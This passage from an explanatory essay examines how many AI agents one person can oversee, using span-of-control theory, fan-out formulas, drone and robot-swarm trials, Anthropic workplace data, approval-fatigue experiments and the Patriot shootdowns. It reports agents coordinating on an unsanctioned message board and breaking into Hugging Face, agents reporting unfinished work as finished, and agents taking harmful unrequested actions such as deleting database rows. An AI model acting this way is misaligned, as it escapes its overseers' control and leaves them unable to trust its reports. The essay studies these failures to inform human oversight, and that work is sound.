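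Simon's objection is weaker for agents in one respect. A lead agent can pass a question along in seconds and draws no salary, so an extra level adds much less delay and expense than a head nurse does. But there is still a delay whenever a question has to reach a human, and each handover may garble the question. The number of layers a large force needs is therefore a separate problem.

### What sets a span, and how agents differ

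How many subordinates one person can direct may depend on several factors. FEMA's *NIMS Management Characteristic* lists the type of incident, the nature of the task, the hazards, and the distances between people. Graicunas's work suggests another factor, how much subordinates' work interlocks, and the officers' ratings point to competence, familiarity and a changeable environment. AI agents differ from soldiers on nearly all of these, and some differences would raise the number while others would lower it.

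One person can direct more subordinates when their tasks are similar. Ford and colleagues cite research showing that standardization and similarity let people get around limits on processing information that psychologists once thought fixed. Fifty agents that issue refunds under the same rules raise the same few questions, so an engineer can answer each question once for all fifty, though a wrong answer also affects all fifty. Groth benefits much less from this because his agents' jobs range from marketing to code.

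One person can direct fewer agents when the agents' work is interdependent. Agents that handle separate orders barely affect one another, so they fall under Graicunas's exception. Carlini's 16 agents shared one codebase, and he had to step in when they overwrote one another's fixes. An overseer can often reduce interdependence by dividing the work differently, which may help more than cutting the number of agents.

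Physical distance hardly matters for supervising agents, which widens the span of control. Some officers in the Army Research Institute's interviews complained that a large area of operations deprived them of face-to-face contact and, with short-range radios, good intelligence. An engineer can open any agent's record from one desk, but reading the records takes time, and a single shift at the retailer produces 80,000 actions.

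The effect of competence on span of control is harder to judge. Eighteen officers above company level said that skilled subordinate commanders made their job easier. Agents are now highly skilled at many tasks, but some have reported unfinished work as finished. If an overseer has to check every claim of success, the agents' skill does little to increase the number one person can direct.

The officers rated familiarity the highest of all the factors, and agents mostly do poorly on it. An agent that starts each session with no memory can build up shared experience with its overseer only through whatever notes it finds. But an overseer who learns how one copy of a model behaves also learns something about every other copy. When the developer replaces the model, the overseer in effect has to start learning again with all of the agents at once.

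Rapid change narrows the span, probably more than any other factor here. Hoover summarizes military theory as saying that wide spans suit centralized battles, which are easy to control, and narrow spans suit decentralized ones, unless the subordinate units can act independently. Battalion officers, who had little time to plan and prepare, rated the complexity of their environment at −2.67, close to the bottom of the scale. Each of the retailer's 50 agents takes 200 actions an hour, so the engineer's picture of what they are all doing is out of date within a minute.

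The span also depends on how much harm each agent can do. An agent that can delete customers' addresses may need as much of the engineer's attention as ten others, while one that can only write drafts needs little. This is Hamilton's rule about responsibility again. An overseer can therefore direct more agents, without becoming more attentive, by limiting what each one is able to do.

### Davenport's limit of ten

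Tom Davenport, a management writer who co-wrote a book on agents, argues that a human can stay in the loop with only a small group of agents, "perhaps fewer than ten". With more than that, he writes in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026), no human or group of humans could keep track of what the agents are doing. He wants governments to outlaw large swarms.

Davenport's main evidence is a series of incidents involving OpenAI's agents. In the best known, the company was testing 1,200 agents that were supposed to work individually. They exchanged 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and 700 of them later broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. He also mentions the roughly 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, because OpenAI could not rule out that they had accessed a human researcher's data.

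Davenport supports this with an argument about monitoring. A Google DeepMind paper on swarms draws on Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how people govern shared resources, and concludes that ease of monitoring matters more than anything else. The paper predicts that agents will monitor one another but acknowledges that nobody has worked out how. Davenport infers that humans will have to do the monitoring, and that they can't if there are too many agents.

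"Fewer than ten" is close to the upper end of the human figures, which go up to seven for FEMA and eleven for the brigade commanders. For someone who has to know everything a group of agents is doing, when their work is fast and interdependent, the evidence on spans supports a number at least that low. But it doesn't support a sharp cutoff, and Davenport offers no measurement of his own. Studies of fan-out, the number of machines one person can run at once before performance falls too far, bear on the figure more directly than Hamilton's knowledge of generals.

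Justifying the ban takes much more than a limit on one person's span of control. That limit applies to how many subordinates report directly to one person, not to the size of the whole force. Armies that accepted Hamilton's three to six stayed large by appointing more officers. Davenport also claims that no group of humans could keep up, but the evidence on spans doesn't support this. The claim might still be true because of speed or cost. At ten agents each, 10,000 agents would need 1,000 overseers, plus people to oversee the overseers. Few companies would pay for that, so a rule requiring it would work much like a ban.

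The incidents also don't show that the number of agents was the cause. A secure test environment would have kept 1,200 agents from escaping, and nine agents could do damage if they escaped from an insecure one. A limit of ten would also have blocked harmless work, such as Carlini's use of 16 agents to write a compiler.

But the Hugging Face case exposes a weakness in wide spans. The best reason to give one person hundreds of subordinates is that their work doesn't interlock. These agents linked their work without permission, so anyone relying on their independence lost that justification without being told. An army would count on its officers to notice, since each officer is close to a few soldiers and has separate judgment. Davenport's proposal depends on whether agents could ever do the officers' job, and a century of experience with human officers can't settle that.

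## Attention: how many machines one person can attend to

Robotics researchers have studied a narrower version of the same problem and have a formula for estimating a person's fan-out. A robot mostly takes up its operator's time, which is easier to measure than the relationships Graicunas counted.

### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* explains the idea with a simple robot that has to cross a field of trees and rocks to reach a target. The operator gives it a direction and a distance. The robot drives until it covers the distance or meets an obstacle, then stops and waits. While it drives, the operator can do something else.

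The neglect time is how long the operator can ignore the robot before its performance, measured here as its speed towards the target, falls below a chosen minimum. More obstacles shorten the neglect time. The interaction time is how long the operator then needs to see what is wrong, decide what to do and give a new direction.

The formula follows in three steps:

1. One full cycle for one robot lasts neglect time + interaction time.
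2. The robot therefore occupies a share of the operator's time equal to interaction time / (neglect time + interaction time). Olsen and Goodrich call this share the robot attention demand.
3. The fan-out is the number of such shares that fit into all of the operator's time, which is 1 divided by the share:

Fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The 1 at the end is the robot that the operator is serving at that moment, while the others run.

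Suppose each of the retailer's agents can work for 30 minutes before it needs the engineer, who then spends 3 minutes on it. The fan-out is 30/3 + 1 = 11. Running all 50 agents would require the engineer to spend only 37 seconds on an agent each time, or the agents to work alone for 147 minutes at a time.

Neglect time and interaction time affect each other, so making machines more independent does not always help the operator. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes instructions in formal logic. It might run for a long time alone, but writing the instructions could take so long that the operator ends up worse off. An engineer who spends an hour writing a brief so that an agent can work for three hours has a fan-out of only 4. Interaction time also tends to rise with the number of machines, because the operator has to remember what each one was doing.

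Better software for the operator can help as much as a better robot. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) uses neglect tolerance to work out how a robot's autonomy and interface together determine how many other things a person can do.

### Time spent waiting

The formula assumes that each machine gets help the moment it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, point out that a machine may have to wait, either because the operator is busy with another machine or because the operator hasn't noticed the problem. (A machine also waits while the operator thinks about what to tell it, but they count that as interaction time.) Their corrected formula is:

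Fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the retailer's agents wait 2 minutes on average, the fan-out falls from 11 to 30/(3 + 2) + 1 = 7. Even an engineer who could settle every request instantly would have a fan-out of only 16 if the agents still waited 2 minutes. Cummings and Mitchell intend the formula as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many machines a given person will manage.

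Waiting time also depends on the number of machines, so the engineer can't assume it will stay at 2 minutes as the group grows.

### Why queues grow so sharply

Under the uncorrected formula, the engineer would work 33 minutes out of every 33 with 11 agents. That is possible only if requests come at even intervals and each takes exactly 3 minutes. In practice, three agents need help within a minute of one another, and then none do for a while. The busy spell leaves a backlog, and the quiet time is lost because the engineer can't answer requests that haven't arrived yet.

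An engineer can work through a backlog only in the time that new requests leave free. If new requests take up half the engineer's time, a 10-minute backlog takes 20 minutes to clear. At 90 percent it takes 100 minutes, and at 95 percent it takes 200, by which time another rush will probably have arrived. The last few agents an engineer adds therefore cause much more waiting than the first few did. The waits grow longer still if one fault makes many agents ask for help at once.

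The backlog has a limit, because an agent that is waiting makes no new requests. If the engineer takes on all 50 agents anyway, one round of 3-minute visits takes 150 minutes. During that time each agent works for 30 minutes, gets 3 minutes of attention and waits for 117. The 50 agents get no more done than 11 agents with perfectly spaced requests would.

### Four drones

Cummings and Mitchell measured the different kinds of waiting in a simulation. Twelve people, most of them cadets or serving officers, each supervised four drones on a mission to destroy air defenses. The drones flew themselves, but the operator had to change the drones' plans when something unexpected happened, such as a new threat on the route. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 such events and one with 13.

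Three people used each of four versions of the software. One showed the schedule as a table and another as a visual timeline. A third added warnings about busy periods ahead and suggestions for avoiding them. In the fourth, the software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

Most of the waiting, 63 percent in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one, happened because the operator hadn't noticed that a drone needed help. Operators forgot to fire and left a drone circling, or let one fly into a danger area. Adding the measured waits to the formula lowered the estimated fan-out by 36 percent even with the software version that fired by itself, and by up to 67 percent with the other versions.

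The version with suggestions did surprisingly badly. Its users became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones, and in the harder session they had longer queues than people who had only the plain timeline. Only three people used each version, so the ranking of the four designs is uncertain, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalizing from so few participants. Still, people missed a lot with only four drones on the screen, so for someone with 50 agents, a display that makes it obvious which one is in trouble may help more than a faster way to answer it.

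### Eight, twelve or sixteen missiles

*Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007) describes an earlier experiment with more machines, in which 42 U.S. Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles in a simulation. The missiles flew themselves, but when an urgent target appeared, the operator had to decide which missile to redirect to it while also handling secondary tasks.

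Operators' performance dropped significantly on three objective measures at 16 missiles, and so did their awareness of the situation. Cummings and Guerlain compare this with studies of air traffic control, in which controllers did worse with 17 aircraft than with 10 or 11.

They also found that performance suffered once people were busy more than about 70 percent of the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite two other studies that support this threshold. The threshold is useful because an overseer can apply it without knowing how long the queues will be. At 70 percent, the retailer's engineer could spend 23 minutes of each 33-minute cycle on requests, enough for 7 agents.

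Nobody in the experiment had 13, 14 or 15 missiles, so the decline could have begun anywhere in that range. Still, 12 is more than Davenport's "perhaps fewer than ten". But the number is specific to this task, in which every missile posed the same kind of decision and the operator could see all of them on one display.

### Commands that cost the same for any number of machines

The formula treats each machine as a separate customer for the operator's time, but some commands reach all of them at once. The robotics researcher Michael Lewis (2013), in *Human Interaction With Multiple Remote Robots*, classifies commands by how the operator's effort grows with the number of robots, n. He borrows the notation that computer scientists use for the growth of a program's running time:

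- O(1), fixed effort. The operator marks an area on a map and the robots spread out to search it. This takes no longer for 200 robots than for 10. In the same way, the retailer's engineer can lower the refund limit for every agent with one change.
- O(n), effort in proportion to the number. Each robot needs its own instruction, or each agent's finished work needs its own review. The fan-out formula describes this case.
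- O(>n), effort that grows faster than the number. The robots depend on one another, as when several have to push a heavy box together, and the operator has to coordinate them. Agents that edit the same code can cause the same trouble. Ten agents form 45 pairs that could conflict, and 50 form 1,225.

Most real work includes all three, and the commands that need individual attention set the limit. An overseer can therefore gain a lot by turning them into fixed-effort commands. Suppose a general rule could answer four out of five requests at the retailer. Once the engineer writes the rule, each agent needs help every 150 minutes instead of every 30, and the fan-out rises from 11 to 51. With 2 minutes of waiting included, it rises from 7 to 31.

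### A hundred robots

The largest field trial of one person directing many machines relied heavily on fixed-effort commands. The trial was part of OFFSET, a program run by DARPA, the U.S. military's research agency, to develop swarms of small robots for fighting in cities. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports on the program's final exercise, held in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, and concludes that one person can supervise such a swarm.

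A "swarm commander" wore a virtual-reality headset in a room with no view of the vehicles, and sent drones and small ground robots to search buildings and to find and secure a target. On the main days of data collection, the swarm had 81 to 93 real vehicles. The team added 30 to 125 simulated ones, which the commander directed in the same way.

Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice. An algorithm used these readings to estimate workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100, with 60 or higher classed as overload. Over 12 shifts, 377 of the 12,181 usable estimates (3.1 percent) were 60 or higher.

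The commander's workload was sometimes well above the average. The day distinguished visitors came to watch, the team wanted as many vehicles in the air and on the road as possible. The commander normally gave blocked vehicles time to resolve the problem on their own, but that day stepped in early and issued many extra commands. In the first 35 minutes of the shift, 16 percent of the workload estimates were in the overload range, compared with about 5 percent for the rest of the shift.

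The day's highest reading came as the commander tried to work out which vehicles were still blocked, and whether returning vehicles had finished their task or been knocked out. The longest unbroken overload lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds, as the commander tried to count how many vehicles were still active and how many needed new batteries. This fits the drone experiment, where noticing problems was also harder than solving them.

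Several things made the arrangement possible:

- The team had written plans for the whole mission beforehand and tried them out in a simulator. The commander could launch a plan in stages.
- The commander chose from a library of ready-made tactics, such as surveying a building. Adams compared this to a quarterback choosing a play, in an account from Oregon State University, and said that no single person could drive that many vehicles individually.
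- Software picked suitable vehicles near the place in question. The commander could also name particular vehicles, but that took more effort.
- The vehicles found their own routes, and the drones flew back by themselves when they had finished.
- Other people watched for safety hazards, changed batteries, and walked through the launch area to "revive" drones that the exercise had knocked out.

There were only two commanders, and both had helped develop the system and had worked on the project since 2017. Although the 100 robots had one commander, many people attended to them. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team, which split the human work into five roles. Its swarm commander planned the mission but did not directly command the swarm.

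The workload figures are also rough. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues estimated the visual part of the workload with a model. The noise meter kept failing, and stress appears to have inflated some of the readings. Rain forced four of the 12 shifts into a hotel conference room, with simulated vehicles only. Most importantly, the workload estimates don't measure how well a commander understands what the swarm is doing, and a commander who isn't overloaded may still understand it poorly.

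The trial refutes any general limit of ten machines per person. But it shows only that one person can launch a hundred robots on prepared tasks, which is much less demanding than following what each robot does. The retailer's engineer has no battery crew, and no blocked icon appears on a map when a refund agent misunderstands a customer.

### What happened at Anthropic

For AI agents, the best figures come from Anthropic, a company that makes them. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied the company's workforce and concluded that human attention had become the bottleneck. By August 2026, interactive agents, which employees direct themselves, were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. This ratio leaves out agents that run entirely on their own, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the study.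 In the research departments, the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that agents needed input from a person for about 80 percent of the elapsed time in sessions at Anthropic. The invented engineer's 50 agents wait for a similar share of the time, 78 percent, but the match means little, since a session at Anthropic can also sit idle because its user has gone to lunch or lost interest.

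It may not matter much if an agent has to wait, either. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, remarks that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A drone that waits for orders burns fuel and may be in danger, but little is lost when an agent sits idle. An overseer of agents can therefore tolerate much more waiting than an overseer of drones, as long as the agents stop when they need help.

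Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need just to read what their agents wrote in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the figures by department:

| Department | Hours to read one week's output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

An engineer who spent a 40-hour week doing nothing but reading, at 250 words a minute, would get through less than a tenth of the agents' output. Much of it probably doesn't need reading, but somebody has to decide which parts do, and reading at that rate all week leaves no time to check whether any of it is true.

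The agents gave their users little help with that choice. One engineer complained that they ask for trivial help as urgently as they would in an emergency, like a child who sounds as alarmed about an unopened juice box as about a bleeding finger. The engineer then has to look into every request to find out whether it can wait, which adds to the interaction time.

Managing agents has also become a larger part of the job. The share of interactive sessions devoted to what the study calls "meta-work", such as building tools to track agents and writing specifications for groups of them, rose from 10 to 22 percent. It was highest in the infrastructure group, at 29 percent. Some employees set up an agent to sort the requests from their other agents. The basic formula omits this overhead because it counts only the time an operator spends on individual machines. If the retailer's engineer spends a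 fifth of the shift on the dashboard and the rules, a fan-out of 11 falls to about 9, before accounting for any waiting.

According to the Korean summary, engineers saved 5.1 times as many code changes per person as in December 2025. The researchers compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not, and the adopters added much more code. Colleagues deleted or reversed code written by agents no more often than code written by people. That is encouraging, but people reverse only the mistakes they notice, and they had read less of the agents' code.

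These figures all come from Anthropic, which is an unusual company. It sells the agents, and one employee described an "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything. It also tripled in size within a year, which could change how people spend their time with or without agents. The researchers caution that engineers didn't adopt agents at random, so the most productive people may have started first. Three of the researchers later took part in a wider study, Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), with interviews at 58 companies. All of those companies use Claude too, and interviews can't measure how long an agent waits. The share of time spent waiting and the reading times could be different at a bank or a hospital, where employees may start fewer agents and have to check each result more thoroughly.

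### When a failing agent looks fine

Neglect time ends when a machine's performance drops, and the formula assumes that the operator can see the drop. This assumption is reasonable for many robots. The simple robot in the field stops at a tree, and a lost drone appears in the wrong place on the map.

Even with robots, apparent progress can mislead the operator. Olsen and Goodrich note that a robot may be closing in on its target quickly while driving into a dead end. In their experiments, people could see the obstacles ahead of the robot, so they often spotted such problems before it did and stepped in.

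The overseer of an AI agent often has no such view. Suppose one of the retailer's agents misreads a rule and starts refunding orders that don't qualify. It keeps working at its usual speed and reports each refund as a success. Its performance has collapsed by the retailer's standards, but nothing changes on the engineer's screen. This danger is realistic because some agents have reported unfinished work as finished.

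The formula's result then depends heavily on what the engineer measures. If the agent asks for help once in an 8-hour shift and needs 3 minutes, its neglect time appears to be 480 minutes, which gives a fan-out of 161. But suppose the agent went wrong after 30 minutes and nobody noticed for the remaining 450. Under Cummings and Mitchell's definition, those 450 minutes are waiting time, so the corrected fan-out is 30/(3 + 450) + 1, or about 1.07.

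Robotics researchers have begun to separate two quantities that neglect time combines. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, base their equation on activity time, which is how long a robot can act before it needs a new command, even if leaving it alone that long would be unwise. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, distinguish how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator thinks it can. The robot's ability limits fan-out, and the operator's estimate affects how close to that limit the operator can get in practice. In the *Fan-Out Revisited* experiment, the two most common formulas both overestimated fan-out.

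An operator who underestimates a robot checks on it too often and runs fewer robots than they could. With AI agents, operators seem more likely to make the opposite mistake, overestimating an agent and checking on it too rarely. A confident report of success makes an agent look more reliable whether or not it is, and a long run of such reports makes people less watchful.

The engineer therefore can't learn an agent's neglect time from the agent's own reports. The engineer needs a separate record, such as the bank's list of payments, to compare with the orders, either by hand or with a program. The interval between comparisons then limits how long a payment error can go unnoticed. The retailer's 50 agents take a total of 200 external actions an hour, so with an hourly comparison, a misreading they all share could affect up to 200 actions before anyone noticed.

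## Approving or vetoing each action

An overseer who can't watch every agent can still demand a say in every external action. The overseer can require approval, so that each action waits for a yes, or keep a veto, so that each action goes ahead unless the overseer says no in time. The two differ little if the overseer reads and answers everything promptly, but if the overseer doesn't answer, work stops under approval and continues under veto.

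### An hour's silence

Suppose the retailer's engineer goes to lunch for an hour, and each of the 50 agents reaches an external action about once every 15 minutes. If the engineer has to approve each action, nearly all the agents are idle and waiting for approval by the time the engineer returns. No customer has suffered from a bad refund, but the retailer has lost most of an hour's work. If the agents can act unless the engineer vetoes the action, they keep working and take about 200 external actions, one of which, on average, does harm.

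Requiring approval is the safer choice only if the delay does no harm. If an agent detects a stolen credit card and needs approval to hold back a parcel, the parcel may have left the warehouse by the time the engineer responds.

A veto gives little protection if the time limit is shorter than the overseer's absences. The operators in Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment had 30 seconds to stop the software from firing. A 30-second limit for vetoing a customer email would be useless to an engineer who looks at the screen every ten minutes. A longer limit gives the engineer more time to stop a harmful email, but it also delays every harmless one.

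### Eighteen seconds for each decision

If the engineer approves all 1,600 external actions in an 8-hour shift, each one gets 18 seconds. In that time, the engineer has to open the request, find the order, check whether the customer has already had a refund, and decide. This leaves no time to answer the agents' questions, improve the rules or take a break. Operators of simulated missiles did worse once they were busy more than about 70 percent of the time, and keeping the engineer below that level would leave less than 13 seconds for each request.

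If a proper check takes two minutes, 1,600 checks take 53 hours. The engineer could do 240 in a shift and would probably come across one of the eight harmful actions. The agents would spend most of the day waiting, so there would be little point in having 50 of them. In practice, an engineer under pressure to keep the work moving will skim the actions instead of checking them properly.

### Why attention fails

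More time would help, but people are bad at looking for something that rarely appears. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this at the request of the Royal Air Force, which suspected that radar operators became less reliable during a long watch. In his clock test, published in 1948, people watched a pointer tick around a blank dial for two hours and had to respond when it occasionally made a double jump. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first half hour and then declined more slowly. An interruption, such as a telephone call, could restore their accuracy.

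The clock test resembles a veto, since the observer watches a long stream of events and acts only occasionally. A 10 percent drop would be tolerable if people started from a high level, but people vetoing agents' actions may not, because a harmful refund can look exactly like a proper one, while the clock's double jump always looks the same.

Even an alert person can trust a machine too much, a tendency called automation bias. In a related effect called anchoring, people are more likely to agree with a machine if they see its answer before forming their own. Approval requests encourage both because the reviewer sees the agent's decision first and only has to agree to it. Experience reinforces the habit of agreeing. At the retailer, 1,592 of the 1,600 external actions are harmless, so an engineer who approves them all without reading them is right 99.5 percent of the time.

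### What approvers miss

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that measured how often human approvers miss dangerous commands. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with a coding agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command would not run even if the tester approved it.

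Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but even testers who had barely started missed about five out of six, so fatigue explains only part of the failure.

The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, so they may have been more careless than an engineer would be with the company's live database. Anthropic also had a reason to welcome the result, because it was replacing most of these requests with an automated check. Still, the testers caught so few of the dangerous commands that an engineer could catch several times as many and still miss most of them.

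At 18 seconds per request, the retailer's engineer finishes the fiftieth after 15 minutes. If the 5 percent rate applied to refunds and emails, the engineer would approve seven or eight harmful actions per shift and catch one every two or three shifts.

In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. On its own, this number proves little, since most requests are harmless and deserve a yes. It is more telling that the same users reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent proposes before it starts work. They evidently can say no to an agent when they have something substantial to judge. (Many of those rejections may be about taste or method rather than safety.)

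Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. These actions happened even though the users had the chance to refuse them. The rate in unflagged sessions is presumably much lower.

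As they gain experience, many users stop approving individual actions. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. Almost all of them had a rule that allowed practically any command. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

People also tend to be less involved when the task is harder. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67 percent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. One likely reason is that complex tasks have more steps, which makes approving each one less practical.

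### Does overseeing wear down the overseer?

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more a machine does by itself, the less practice its operator gets and the less the operator knows about the current situation. But the operator still has to take over when the machine fails, which tends to happen in rare and difficult cases that the operator is now less prepared to handle.

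Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To judge an agent's request, a person has to keep track of its plan, what it has done so far and what could go wrong. The same person usually also wants the agent to get on with the job.
2. Agents produce more material than anyone can follow, so people fall back on shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, trust that an agent will do what its plan describes, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests.
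3. People who hand over the work lose practice in doing it, and newcomers may never learn it. Both then find it harder to recognize a bad action.
4. Developers may use people's approvals to evaluate and train agents. If tired people approve whatever is easy to skim, training can favor confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which makes the next round of oversight worse.

The first two steps have good support, including Anthropic's experiment. The evidence for lasting damage is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on self-reports and on a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI, which is a different task from supervising agents. They present the training loop as a possibility and don't show that it has happened.

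They propose six kinds of remedy:

- Strategic friction makes the overseer think before answering. The overseer might record a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or say what evidence would change it.
- Decision design saves the overseer's attention for choices that need human judgment, and puts related actions together so that the overseer can review them as a batch.
- Behavioral monitoring looks for signs of failing oversight, such as review times that shrink while the approval rate stays the same. An employer can also plant known errors and see whether the overseer catches them.
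- Training and exercises include doing the underlying work regularly without AI.
- Workload and scheduling measures include compulsory breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts.
- Role design means choosing overseers who know the work, don't benefit from saying yes, and don't have to meet targets for output.

Several of these are hard to combine with one person overseeing many agents. Rotation and shifts need a second overseer. Adding 10 seconds of friction to each of the 1,600 requests would take almost four and a half hours of the engineer's day, so friction makes sense only after decision design has cut the number of requests. Mitchell and colleagues warn that behavioral monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike systems that stop them from relying too much on AI.

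People may adapt to overseeing agents, as they did to using search engines. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the two differ because a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts, and the user has to keep up with its plan while the agent carries it out. This difference makes adapting harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. Experienced Claude Code users have adapted in one way, by approving fewer actions individually and interrupting more often. Nobody has shown whether they catch more mistakes as a result.

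Better tools might also help, for example by explaining more clearly what an agent is about to do. Mitchell and colleagues agree in part, but note that users rarely study explanations closely and that a wrong explanation can itself anchor their judgment.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The U.S. Army learned about both approval and veto through painful experience with Patriot, an air-defense system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles to destroy them. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if the operator authorizes it, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it.

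Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft would be at that height, and in a nuclear war the risk of a mistake would matter less than the risk of being late. Patriot works lower, in crowded skies. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, the guidance was not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step, so crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. According to Hawley, apparent success then made the Army complacent.

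During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F-18, killing three airmen. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) points out that these two friendly aircraft were 18 percent of the 11 targets American Patriot units fired on in that campaign.

#### The Tornado

The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait on March 22 when a Patriot battery picked it up. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the battery crew's radar display showed a symbol indicating an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming directly towards them. They sent a signal asking the aircraft to identify itself as a friend and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

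The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power without warning in the cockpit. The battery lacked the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery and didn't have the wider picture of who was in the air. The software defined an anti-radiation missile so broadly that the definition included a Tornado coming in to land.

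If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. U.S. Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to the American Forces Press Service (2004).

By the Ministry of Defence's account, the crew decided to launch, so a person did approve it. That approval added almost no protection, because an approver can judge only the picture they are given, and everything on the display supported launching. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) analyzes the accident with a method developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who holds that most accidents happen when a controller's picture of a process doesn't match the process itself.

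#### The F-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. This looked like an approval step, but the order that allowed a launcher to fire sounded like an order to prepare it.

Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the officer only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired at once. Its missile searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found the F-18 instead.

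An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the missile in flight. Hawley thought the board was being unfair and judging with hindsight. The officer still had a veto after the launch, but to use it, the officer would have had to realize within moments that a launch had begun and that the track was false.

#### What the investigators concluded

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, identified three shortfalls. The identification equipment performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. The air-defense systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". And Patriot's largely automatic protocol, run by operators who had learned to trust the software, suited a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq, Patriot engaged only nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights, so even a very low error rate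 was likely to kill somebody.

The Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control of the system, with changes to the software, displays and training. But it judged Patriot's missile defense a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine enemy missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths.

Hawley's 2007 report traces the shootdowns to decisions made years earlier. Designers automated what they could and left the rest to operators, without finding out whether people could do it. Tests had shown that the software misclassified aircraft, but the operators' training consisted mostly of rote drills and never included that information.

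Operators' skills had also faded, much as Bainbridge would have predicted. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had become worse at keeping track of everything in the air because their training had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years. Narrow training caused at least part of the decline, so automation wasn't the only cause.

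Hawley became less hopeful than the Board about putting a person in charge of the machine. The general who asked his laboratory to investigate had described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In 2004, the laboratory recommended that soldiers make the final decision on firing. By 2017, after the Army had changed the training and the chain of command, similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. Hawley wrote that a system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, and that it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

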